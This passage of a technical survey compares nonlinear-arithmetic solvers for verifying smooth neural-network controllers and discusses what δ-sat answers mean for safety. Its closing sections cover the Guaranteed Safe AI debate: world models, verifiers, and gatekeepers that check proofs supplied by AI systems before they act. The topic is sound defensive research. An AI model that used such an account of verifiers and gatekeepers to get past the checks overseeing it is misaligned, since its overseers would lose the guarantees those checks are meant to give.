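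Daggitt and colleagues completed the safety proof for the car in four theorem provers. They also proved that a medical device with a neural controller and continuous dynamics stays safe for all time, which they believe is the first such result in a general-purpose theorem prover.

In the car example, the network verifier only has to check one copy of the network on a two-dimensional box, however long the car drives. The framework uses Marabou for such queries. For a small tanh network, dReal could check the same condition.

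## dReal compared with other solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic

No known method decides every formula with exp or tanh exactly, so every solver for such formulas involves a compromise. dReal always stops, but for a formula with solutions it can only return δ-sat. Other solvers accept fewer functions, give up on some formulas, or may run forever.

### iSAT and HySAT

iSAT searches over intervals as dReal does, but its search takes place inside the SAT solver. HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3 are successive implementations of the same algorithm. The third accepts real and integer variables, polynomials and transcendental functions, according to Scheibler (2016), in *iSAT3 Manual*.

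Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe how it works. The solver first breaks each constraint into primitive ones with a single operation, such as h = x + y or h = sin(x), and adds variables for the intermediate results. It then runs the usual loop of a SAT solver on truth values and intervals together:

- Decide: choose a truth value, or split an interval and continue with one half.
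- Propagate: derive truth values from the clauses and contract the intervals.
- Resolve conflicts: when the constraints contradict each other, find the bounds responsible and add a clause that rules out their combination.

For example, let s = x₁ + x₂ and y = tanh(s) − tanh(s/2), and let a formula contain the clause "y ≥ 0.30 or z ≥ 1". The solver splits intervals until x₁ ≤ 0.25, x₂ ≤ 0.5 and z < 1. The clause then requires y ≥ 0.30, but y is below 0.28 whenever s ≤ 0.75, so contraction empties the interval for s. The bounds s ≤ 0.75 and z < 1 caused this conflict, so the solver can learn the clause "s > 0.75 or z ≥ 1". This rules out a triangle of inputs, including many outside the current box. dReal's explanations list constraints but no bounds, so emptying one box doesn't help it rule out neighbouring boxes.

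To keep the search finite, iSAT ignores new bounds that improve too little on the old ones and doesn't split intervals below a minimum width. If a box survives, iSAT returns "candidate solution", which means that every primitive constraint has a solution in the box, though the constraints may have none in common. Suppose the minimum improvement and minimum width are both 0.01 and the constraints are y = x and y = x + 0.005. The box with x and y in [0, 0.01] can survive as a candidate solution, although a δ-complete solver must return unsat for δ = 0.001. A candidate solution therefore guarantees less than δ-sat. The user controls the width of the box but sets no tolerance for the constraints.

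### Early results on sigmoid networks

*Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023) dates the first work on verifying networks with an SMT solver to 2010. In that work, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella used HySAT on an approximation of a network with three hidden sigmoid neurons. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) gives the network's size as six nodes, presumably because it also counts inputs and outputs. *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (Tacchella, 2012), a later evaluation of several solvers, still called such networks an outstanding challenge.

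Scheibler and colleagues used iSAT3 to check a sigmoid network that balances a pole on a moving cart. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* reports that the network has 26 nodes. Each control step lasts 20 milliseconds, and the formula contains a copy of the network and the cart's equations for every step. The time limit was 900 seconds.

| Property | Steps | Plain translation | With dedicated functions |
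|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 1 | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |
| simple | 3 | 660 s | 0.4 s |
| simple | 4 | timeout | 0.4 s |
| simple | 500 | out of memory | 75 s |
| complex | 2 | 78 s | 0.5 s |
| complex | 3 | timeout | 1.0 s |
| complex | 10 | timeout | 1.7 s |

The plain translation needs more than 400 constraints for each step of the cart's motion. Scheibler and colleagues therefore added functions to iSAT3 that compute the network's output and the cart's next state directly, leaving the solver with five important variables per step. This extended the simple proof from 0.06 to 10 seconds of simulated time. Interval widths also became a problem, and the 500-step run needed numbers with 1,024 binary digits.

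The researchers considered the verification problem unsolved because they could handle only very basic safety properties. Their proofs are also about a numerical approximation of the cart's motion, because iSAT3 doesn't support differential equations. They replaced the equations with a Runge-Kutta method, and the proofs don't account for its error. dReach encloses the exact solutions instead.

Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, added a sigmoid contractor to iSAT. They compared it with building the sigmoid from iSAT's basic operations and with approximating the sigmoid. The two exact encodings, the contractor and the one built from basic operations, clearly outperformed the approximation.

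### Exact answers for polynomials

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a method by George Collins, always stops with an exact answer for polynomial formulas. It divides the space of all variables into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. Testing one point per cell is then enough to decide the formula.

The method has two phases. Projection eliminates one variable at a time and computes new polynomials whose roots mark where the arrangement of cells changes. Lifting starts with the last remaining variable, picks a value at each root and between neighbouring roots, substitutes these values and continues with the next variable.

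Ábrahám and Kremer's *SMT Solving for Arithmetic Theories* gives the example x² + y² < 1 and x ≥ 1. Eliminating y leaves the roots x = −1 and x = 1, which divide the x-axis into cells. Only the cells x = 1 and x > 1 satisfy x ≥ 1. The first constraint becomes y² < 0 at x = 1 and y² < −3 at x = 2, the sample point for x > 1. Neither has a solution, so the answer is unsat.

The two-neuron network N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) also becomes a polynomial problem with the substitution t = tanh(x/2). N(x) ≥ 0.31 turns into

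t³ + 0.31t² − t + 0.31 ≤ 0, with t between 0 and 0.762.

The polynomial's only real root is about −1.28, which is outside the interval, so the polynomial has the same sign on the whole interval. Its value at t = 0.5 is 0.0125, so it is positive throughout, which proves the property. With the bound 0.30, the polynomial has roots at about 0.472 and exactly 0.5, and the violations lie between them. Since N's exact maximum M is a root of m⁴ + 11m² − 1, the method can also prove that N never exceeds M, which dReal cannot.

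Existing tools need time and memory that grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is 16 for two variables, 65,536 for four and more than 10¹⁹ for six. Modern solvers are designed to avoid computing all the cells. Z3 assigns values to the variables one at a time and, after a conflict, computes only a cell around the current values. cvc5 uses a related method, cylindrical algebraic coverings, which collects conflicting ranges for a variable until they cover the whole real line.

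None of these methods applies directly to exp or tanh. The substitution above works for N but not for a typical trained network. When it doesn't work, the user has to approximate the activation functions or choose polynomial ones, as Abate and colleagues did for their Lyapunov functions.

### Replacing functions with bounds

MathSAT and cvc5 handle exp by incremental linearisation (summarised in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026). The solver treats the result of every nonlinear operation as an unknown number and solves the remaining linear problem. If this has no solution, neither does the original formula. Otherwise, the solver checks the solution and, if it is spurious, adds linear inequalities that exclude it.

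For N(x) ≥ 0.31, the first linear solution might be x = 1, h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.5, where h₁ is tanh(x) and h₂ is tanh(x/2). Since tanh(1) is only about 0.762, the solver can add the tangent of tanh at x = 1 as an upper bound on h₁. Chords give lower bounds on h₂. Six lines limit h₁ − h₂ to about 0.307, which is enough for this property. They are the tangents of tanh at 0.8, 1.05 and 1.3, and the chords of tanh(x/2) on [0, 0.8], [0.8, 1.3] and [1.3, 2]. In practice, the user has to write tanh using exp, and the solver bounds exp instead.

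These are the same kind of lines that bound-propagation verifiers use, but the solver adds them only where they are needed to rule out a spurious solution. An unsat answer is exact, but the process may not end. Satisfiable formulas are difficult because linear solvers return rational numbers, which almost never satisfy h₁ = tanh(x) exactly, so the solver needs a separate argument that a true solution exists.

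The theorem prover MetiTarski replaces each transcendental function with curved upper and lower bounds that the user supplies, then passes the result to a decision procedure for polynomials. For x between 0 and 2, tanh(x) is at most x(15 + x²)/(15 + 6x²), and tanh(x/2) is at least 6x/(12 + x²). The difference between these expressions never exceeds about 0.302, so this single pair of bounds proves that N stays below 0.31, but not that it stays below 0.301, which is also true. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues point out that MetiTarski relies entirely on the bounds it starts with and cannot prove that a formula has a solution.

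### Other solvers with a tolerance

ksmt also learns clauses from conflicts. When the values chosen so far contradict a nonlinear constraint, it adds a linear constraint that excludes them and their surroundings. *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* uses a modulus of continuity to calculate how large an area each such step can exclude, and also proposes linear constraints that hold only locally. The theory covers exponential and trigonometric functions, but according to Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, the tool does not support them.

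Yices-TRA extends the SMT solver Yices2 with sine and exp. It replaces these functions with unknowns and uses Yices2's exact procedure to find values that satisfy the remaining polynomial constraints. It then evaluates each original constraint at these values with interval arithmetic, until the resulting interval is narrower than δ. If the constraint is false, the solver adds polynomial bounds or, for exp, also ratios of polynomials, which approximate the function well on an interval at least 2 wide. If the computed interval contains zero and doesn't settle whether the constraint holds, the solver treats the constraint as satisfied up to δ.

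Yices-TRA can therefore return sat, unsat or δ-sat, and the tolerance never affects purely polynomial constraints. The answer also depends on how the query is written. If N(x) ≥ 0.30 is written in nested form, evaluating it at x = 1.061 proves that the constraint holds there, so the solver can return sat. If the formula instead contains the equation h₁ = tanh(x), the solver would have to show that h₁ − tanh(x) is exactly zero, which interval arithmetic can almost never do.

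A second mode starts with δ = 1 and halves it after every δ-sat result. This automates rerunning dReal with smaller tolerances, but keeps the bounds learned so far. The mode returns only sat or unsat and may run forever. Even with a fixed δ, the paper proves that the answers are correct but not that the solver always stops.

### Verified satisfiable answers

Enrico Lipparini and Ratschan address the weak side of δ-sat directly. In *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem*, they search for evidence that a formula has an exact solution, in a form that a separate program can check. A certificate has three parts:

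- a choice of one constraint from every clause,
- fixed values for some variables, which leave as many equations as unknowns,
- a box for the remaining variables in which the inequalities hold everywhere and the equations have a nonzero topological degree.

The nonzero topological degree proves that the equations have a solution in the box, as in the quasi-decision procedure of Franek and colleagues. The certificate doesn't need to include the solution, which may have no finite description.

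UGOTNL first turns the formula into a nonnegative function that is zero at every solution. It looks for up to 100 local minima of this function and starts with the lowest. Near each one, it chooses constraints that almost hold, fixes variables and tries larger and larger boxes, starting with sides of length 10⁻²⁰.

When the formula for N(x) ≥ 0.30 gives each neuron its own variable, the tool can fix x = 1.061, which leaves three equations for h₁, h₂ and y. A box with sides of 0.0002 around the values 0.78605, 0.48576 and 0.30028 completes the certificate, because y stays above 0.30 throughout the box and the equations have topological degree 1 on it.

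The inputs of a feedforward network determine the values of all its neurons, so a certificate of this kind proves no more than running the network on those inputs with outward rounding. The method is more useful when equations restrict the inputs or outputs. For x₁² + x₂² = 1, the tool can fix x₁ at 0.3. The left side is then below 1 at x₂ = 0.95 and above 1 at x₂ = 0.96, which proves that a solution lies in between.

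For bounded systems of equations and inequalities, Lipparini and Ratschan prove that a variant of their procedure stops if the system robustly has no solution, or if it robustly has one and the equations remain robust after fixing suitable variables. UGOTNL itself only searches for solutions and returns "unknown" if it finds no certificate.

### The solvers side by side

The last column covers results on smooth networks, including the dReal results from earlier sections.

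| Solver | Functions | Answers | Always stops? | Results on smooth networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | polynomials, exp, trigonometric, hyperbolic | exact unsat; δ-sat | yes, on bounded problems | tanh certificates with two layers of 64 neurons |
| iSAT3 | polynomials, exp, trigonometric | exact unsat; candidate solution | yes | sigmoid controller with 26 nodes |
| Z3 and cvc5, algebraic methods | polynomials | exact sat and unsat | yes, but often too slowly | polynomial networks only |
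| MathSAT and cvc5, linearisation | also exp and sine | exact sat and unsat | no | MathSAT: sigmoid networks with up to 32 neurons |
| MetiTarski | functions with supplied bounds | exact unsat | no guarantee of a proof | none |
| ksmt | in theory, all computable functions | exact sat and unsat; δ-sat | δ-complete version, on bounded problems | none |
| UGOTNL | polynomials, exp, trigonometric | sat with certificate; unknown | yes, within its search limits | none |
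| Yices-TRA | polynomials, exp, sine | exact sat and unsat; δ-sat | no guarantee | none |

Apart from UGOTNL's certificates, even the exact answers depend on the solver's code and libraries, as dReal's do.

### Benchmark results

In the newest comparison, Gallego-Hernández and colleagues ran their solver, Yices-TRA, against MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal on 2,512 formulas with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. With δ = 0.001, Yices-TRA returned 954 unsat, 101 sat and 230 δ-sat answers. dReal returned 643 unsat and 558 δ-sat answers. MathSAT came within 44 of Yices-TRA's unsat count but was much slower on many formulas.

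Yices-TRA proved unsat for 226 (about 40%) of the formulas on which dReal had returned δ-sat. The reverse happened only nine times. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues conclude that δ-sat should not be read as "probably satisfiable". Both answers can be correct for the same formula, so these disagreements need not be errors. dReal performed very similarly with δ = 10⁻⁹, which suggests that many of the 226 formulas would have a solution if their constraints were relaxed very slightly. Solvers that treat polynomial constraints exactly have an advantage on such formulas.

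The 40% figure cannot be applied to neural networks, because the study reports no network results and the figure depends on how many formulas in the collection are close to a tie. A network property with a comfortable margin would not produce this kind of disagreement.

Guidotti and colleagues tested networks, but not with dReal. They trained small networks to predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine sensor readings. The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two layers of 16 and 8 or 32 and 16. In each query, they checked whether changing the inputs by at most 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 could change an output by at least 0.1 or 1. The time limit was one hour.

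| Activation | Queries | MathSAT | cvc5 | Z3 | Yices2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 30 | 29 | 29 | 26 | 26 |
| sigmoid | 30 | 7 | 0 | not supported | not supported |
| tanh | 30 | 0 | 0 | not supported | not supported |

MathSAT took 2 to 6 seconds for the sigmoid network with 16 neurons, 54 to 796 seconds for the one with 16 and 8, and 1,475 seconds for the only query it solved with 32 neurons. All seven queries it solved were unsatisfiable and asked about the larger output change of 1. On the ReLU networks, every solved query about the smaller change of 0.1 was satisfiable, so many of the unsolved sigmoid queries may have solutions that MathSAT could not confirm.

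The encoding may explain part of the difference between sigmoid and tanh. Guidotti and colleagues wrote the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with one exponential, but tanh as a fraction with two different exponentials, e^x and e^(−x). The equivalent form 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1) needs only one. The study used the solvers' default settings and doesn't measure what a better encoding could achieve.

Lipparini and Ratschan tested their solver, UGOTNL, on 1,931 formulas from dReal's own collection and from models of hybrid systems. Other solvers, including dReal, iSAT3, MathSAT and cvc5, had found 736 of them unsatisfiable and 174 satisfiable. UGOTNL's best configuration proved 427 satisfiable within 1,000 seconds each, including 334 that no other solver had settled. Checking a certificate typically took about 0.1% of the time needed to find it. UGOTNL never returns unsat, so the count measures only how well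 it finds solutions. The paper does not report how many of the 334 formulas dReal had answered with δ-sat.

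## Whether satisfiability up to a perturbation is good enough for safety claims

Gao and colleagues intended δ-complete procedures for work in which a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as verifying control systems. Their 2012 argument for relying on the answers has four steps:

1. If the answer is unsat, the system is safe within the bounds of the query.
2. If the answer is δ-sat, the system is unsafe or a perturbation of at most δ would make it unsafe.
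3. A system that such a small perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice.
4. Engineers can therefore rely on both answers.

Gao and colleagues make an exception for theorem proving, where one-sided errors "are not directly useful" because robustness plays no part. Much of the work on smooth networks falls under this exception, because claims such as "N stays below 0.31" and "V decreases everywhere in D" are mathematical statements about fixed functions, and a δ-sat answer leaves them unproved.

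### The plant behind an unsat answer

An unsat answer is exact for the formula, but the formula contains only a model of the plant, the physical system being controlled. The earlier barrier example used ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x), starting states in [−1, 1], unsafe states where |x| ≥ 1.8 and the certificate B(x) = x² − 2.25. Suppose the real plant follows ẋ = ax − 2 tanh(x), and the engineer assumed a = 1.

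| True value of a | B at x = ±1.5 | Trajectories from [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls at a rate of 0.93 | stay safe |
| 1.4 | rises at a rate of 0.87 | stay safe |
| 1.6 | rises at a rate of 1.77 | can reach 1.8 |

The unsat answer is correct for the model with a = 1, but if the true value is 1.6, the real system can still become unsafe. El Mabsout's thesis on autonomous systems, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), makes the general point that formal guarantees hold in an ideal model and are only as good as that model. It adds that defining a suitable model is still an open problem for many complex systems. The unsat answer also doesn't cover states outside the box or inside an excluded ball, and it ignores rounding in the deployed network.

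With a = 1.4, B is no longer a certificate, but a barrier closer to the starting states, x² − 1.21, proves that the system is still safe. A counterexample to a certificate therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe, or even close to unsafe. For invariants, which are sets of states that a system never leaves, Gao and colleagues say only that δ-sat means the proposed invariant fails or would fail under a small perturbation. The second step of their argument works for queries that search for an unsafe trajectory, as dReach's do, but not for queries about Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates.

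### Perturbations with and without a physical meaning

The tolerance relaxes the terms of a formula. This relaxation may or may not correspond to something that could happen to the system, depending on what the terms stand for.

*Descriptive Control Theory* gives a favourable case, which asks whether a system that starts at x = 0 can reach x = 1. The relaxed formula has three tolerances: δ₁ for the starting state, δ₂ for the difference between the end state and the solution of the differential equation, and δ₃ for the target. If x is a position in metres, δ₁ = 0.001 allows for a placement error of one millimetre. El Mabsout's example of an oven that must stay below 400 °F is similar. Relaxing "temperature ≥ 400" by 2 gives "temperature ≥ 398", so a δ-sat answer means the oven may overheat if the model's temperatures can be two degrees too low.

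Perturbing the formula accounts less well for disturbances that act continuously. Suppose a vehicle should stand still but drifts at one millimetre per second, so that it is a metre away after 1,000 seconds. If the formula describes those 1,000 seconds as a single step, relaxing the start and end positions by one millimetre each allows for a displacement of only two millimetres.

Other perturbations match no physical event. Programs often represent an angle by its cosine c and sine s, with the constraint c² + s² = 1. With δ = 0.001, c = 1 and s = 0.03 satisfy the weakened constraint, although no angle has that cosine and sine. Likewise, if the formula has a variable for each neuron's output, the weakening lets the output of a tanh neuron be wrong by 0.001, thousands of times the error of a good 32-bit implementation. A solver could therefore report a collision between a robot arm and a wall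 that happens only if the arm has an impossible orientation or its controller miscalculates tanh.

### Safe systems that a small perturbation breaks

*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* contains a simple system that is safe but fails the robustness test. An object starts at rest against a wall at x = 0 and accelerates away from it:

ẋ = v, v̇ = 1.

The system's position is x = t²/2, which is never negative. If we replace the first equation with ẋ = v − ε, the position becomes t²/2 − εt, which is negative between t = 0 and t = 2ε. This happens for every positive ε, so the system should not count as safe by the standard of the 2012 argument.

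Whether that verdict is reasonable depends on what v means. If v is a boat's speed through the water, ε is a current that pushes the boat towards the wall, but a current of one millimetre per second would carry it at most half a micrometre past the starting point. If v is the object's actual velocity, ẋ = v is true by definition, so no disturbance can change it. A disturbance could only weaken the acceleration, and the object would still move away from the wall.

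The paper proposes a weaker notion, topological robustness, which this system satisfies. It requires the system to start inside the safe region or on its edge, and to be strictly inside at every later time.

This difference matters for proofs that cover all future time. Another example in the paper is a cart whose position x must stay between −2 and 2. Its controller sets a new velocity at least every half second. When x ≥ 1 it sets the velocity to −1, when x ≤ −1 it sets it to 1, and otherwise it may set any velocity between −1 and 1. A cart that starts at zero never gets further than 1.5 from it, which leaves a margin of 0.5.

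To prove safety for all time, one can show that a step from any state with |x| ≤ 2 stays in this range. But the step may start at x = −2, with the cart already on the edge. The weakened query therefore has a solution for every δ, even though the cart itself never comes near the edge. The paper concludes that earlier notions of approximate decidability cannot support such inductive arguments.

Reformulating the proof can sometimes restore the margin. If every step lasts exactly half a second, we can use the range |x| ≤ 1.75 instead. Each step then ends with |x| at most 1.5, and the cart stays within 1.75 during the step, so both conditions hold with a margin of 0.25.

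*Descriptive Control Theory* gives a different argument for requiring robustness. It argues that for properties such as stability, engineers already want the strengthened version rather than the exact one. This is sensible when the strengthening corresponds to errors that can occur, but it doesn't justify rejecting a design because of an impossible angle.

### Putting physical errors into the formula

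Gao and colleagues suggest choosing δ from the known error of a sensor or model. This can give δ-sat a physical meaning if the constraints are suitably scaled, but it does not strengthen an unsat answer, which does not guarantee a margin of size δ.

The barrier example shows how this can mislead. Let a = 1.2, and suppose the sensor that measures x can be wrong by 0.1, so the engineer sets δ = 0.1. At x = 1.5, B falls at a rate of only 0.031, but the original formula has no solution, so unsat is a correct answer. If the sensor reads 1.4 instead of 1.5, an error the engineer meant to allow for, the controller pushes back less and B rises at a rate of 0.088, so the certificate fails.

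It is safer to give each physical error its own variable. For a growth rate known to within 10% of 1 and a sensor error e of up to 0.1, the query for the decrease condition is

−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 0.9 ≤ a ≤ 1.1 and −0.1 ≤ e ≤ 0.1

and x² = 2.25 and 2x(ax − 2 tanh(x + e)) ≥ 0.

In the worst case, a is 1.1 and the sensor reads 0.1 too close to zero, and B still falls at a rate of 0.36. dReal must therefore return unsat with its default δ of 0.001. This result covers every combination of the two errors, including errors that change over time. δ now has only a numerical role, and the user can make it as small as the running time permits. The drawback is that the solver has two more variables to split.

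Margins are also more informative in physical units. El Mabsout describes a logic that attaches a robustness value to each condition, such as 200 − |x| for |x| < 200. In the barrier example, where a is at most 1.1, the certificate still holds for sensor errors up to about 0.32, which an engineer can compare with the sensor's data sheet.

In the crosswind example of Daggitt and colleagues, the theorem includes the physical tolerances. If the sensor error is at most e and the network's condition holds with bound c, the car's distance from the centre stays below 1 + 3e + c. With c = 1.25 and e = 0.25, this is exactly 3, the limit in the proof, so a sensor error of 0.3 would invalidate the argument. The proof would cover that error if a verifier could prove the network's condition with c = 1.1 for readings up to 3.3, so lowering c by 0.15 allows 0.05 more sensor error.

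### Rejecting and accepting a design

Rejecting a design because of a δ-sat answer is cautious, since it may rule out a good design but never lets an unsafe one pass. When the query concerns a certificate, it makes more sense to reject only the certificate and look for another.

An unsat answer justifies accepting a design to the extent that the formula describes the real system. The tolerance does not weaken this justification.

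A δ-sat answer does not justify accepting a design. The tolerance δ limits only how far the returned point can fall short of being a violation, so an actual violation can be much larger than δ. For example, with δ = 0.001 and the query N(x) ≥ 0.2, the solver may return x = 1.061, where N exceeds the bound by 0.1.

A failed search for counterexamples does not prove safety either, as the 21-point test of N showed, and a solver that runs out of time leaves the property undecided. A certificate returned with δ-sat still needs the second query to rule out violations.

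### What a verification report should disclose

Readers can judge a claim only if they can reconstruct the query. Ammann (2026) describes the same problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. When a proof passes between organisations, for example from a vendor to a regulator, people who did not produce it need good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

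Several of the studies in earlier sections show what can go wrong when details are missing or inconsistent.

| Item to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The solver's input file, the model of the plant and the network's weights | Printed formulas contain slips. The pendulum formula of Kong and colleagues has x₂ where the derivative needs x₂². |
| The encoding of the neurons and any scaling of constraints | Both change how far δ relaxes the property. |
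| The box | In the example file for dReach, a speed limit of 18 excludes every trajectory that reaches the ground. |
| The radius of any excluded ball | The query and the pseudocode of Chang and colleagues give different radii. |
| Any conditions relaxed by hand | Chang and colleagues relaxed some conditions slightly, and their unsat answers prove only the relaxed versions. |
| δ | A δ-sat answer means little without it. Vertovec and colleagues do not give the δ of their dReal runs. |
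| The margin | An unsat answer alone doesn't show how close the system comes to a violation. |
| The versions of the solver and its libraries | The interval library that bounds exp and tanh can differ between installations. |
| The time limit and all unfinished runs | Readers might otherwise mistake a timeout for a successful check. |

Proving a margin takes a little extra work. To show that N stays below 0.31 by some margin, the user can also submit N(x) ≥ 0.301. An unsat answer proves a margin of at least 0.009. To test the margin for physical errors, the user can widen the range of a variable such as e until the answer changes.

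### The debate on provable safety for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods for AI systems far more capable than a pendulum controller. Each method has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which must check the AI system's outputs before they reach the world. A dReal query has the same parts on a smaller scale: the differential equation is the world model, the barrier or Lyapunov conditions are the specification, and the solver is the verifier.

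Critics doubt that this approach can be extended to the real world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that software could hardly obtain accurate enough models and data about initial conditions for strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises three related objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*:

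- Even small language models have billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle.
- Proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to the model that runs.
- A world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality.

The dReal results support the first objection, since a certificate with three layers of 128 neurons was already too large for the solver. The second objection is too sweeping, because a proof about real numbers can still hold in finite-precision arithmetic when the margin exceeds the rounding error. For N, the margin is large enough in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 8-bit arithmetic. The third objection raises the same difficulty as the unknown growth rate a.

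Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the third objection with the idea of a sound overapproximation. For example, a world model can use an upper bound of 50 on a temperature instead of an exact prediction, and a proof that relies only on this bound is valid if the bound is true. The range from 0.9 to 1.1 for the growth rate is also an overapproximation. It can make a proof possible for an unknown plant, but someone still has to establish the range by measurement.

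In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". He accepts that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, and the neural certificates in the earlier sections belong to such domains. He also argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if one believed the guarantee, but monitoring is still useful when the guarantee is conditional. The proof for the barrier example assumes that a is at most 1.1, and a monitor can check whether the plant's behaviour is still consistent with that assumption.

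Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agrees in another comment that verifying the weights of large transformers is unlikely to be practical. He wants to put a small "gatekeeper" program between the AI system and its actions. The AI system must supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper checks the proof. Hatfield-Dodds had objected that, for machines that synthesise DNA, nobody can prove a sequence safe for humans. Omohundro replies that the gatekeeper would only check whether a sequence is on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. The formal property is then simple because the board has already made the difficult judgement.

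### Positions in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticises the 2024 proposal more directly, arguing that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model is fundamentally wrong. The case a = 1.6 is a small example of this problem, and lowering δ would not prevent it.

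Some papers claim that verification has deeper limits. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) states that verifying safety is coNP-complete even with a nonzero error tolerance. It concludes, partly from a separate argument about the information in safety rules, that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. The complexity result is consistent with the NP-completeness of the δ-SMT problem, because proving safety means proving that no violation exists. But the result gives little support to the paper's conclusion, because it describes worst cases and solvers handle many individual problems of this kind. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound verification system has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. These limits do not apply to bounded properties of computable functions that hold with a margin, because a δ-complete solver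 can prove any such property once δ is small enough.

Supporters have changed their plans. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped the part of its programme for training specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than expected. It also extended its toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to software and hardware verification, with a verified firewall as a leading example. Ordinary program proofs are exact and need no δ, so this change reduces the role of numerical solvers. In 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* goes further and wants to make artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with at least quantitative safety bounds.

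Neural certificates still have a place in ARIA's plan. Ammann describes them as compact objects that take much less computation to check than to find, so AI systems can search for them while the checker stays small and trusted. For smooth networks, the evidence on checking time is mixed. Checking was much quicker than training for Chang and colleagues' certificates, but it took hours for Liu and colleagues' three-layer network. dReal is also not a small checker, because it relies on numerical libraries and its current version has no documented proof output.

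### The tolerance and the missing specification

Beyond small controllers, the tolerance is a much smaller obstacle than the lack of a specification. If a property holds with a margin, a user can calculate the effects of δ and lower it until it no longer matters. A more precise solver would not help with a property that nobody has written down. For example, a solver can check whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph change a classifier's answer, but no formula defines the set of all photographs that show a pedestrian. Another commenter on Ammann's post asks how to construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

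For large physical systems such as power grids, the specification is largely available, because limits on voltage and frequency are easy to write as inequalities. The harder parts are modelling the grid and handling the size of the formula. The tolerance can also matter, because slack accumulates across many neurons and time steps.

Ammann expects that as proof search improves, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Her programme would express some specifications as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Setting that limit requires deciding which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk is acceptable. Under the programme, these are questions for the people affected as well as for engineers.
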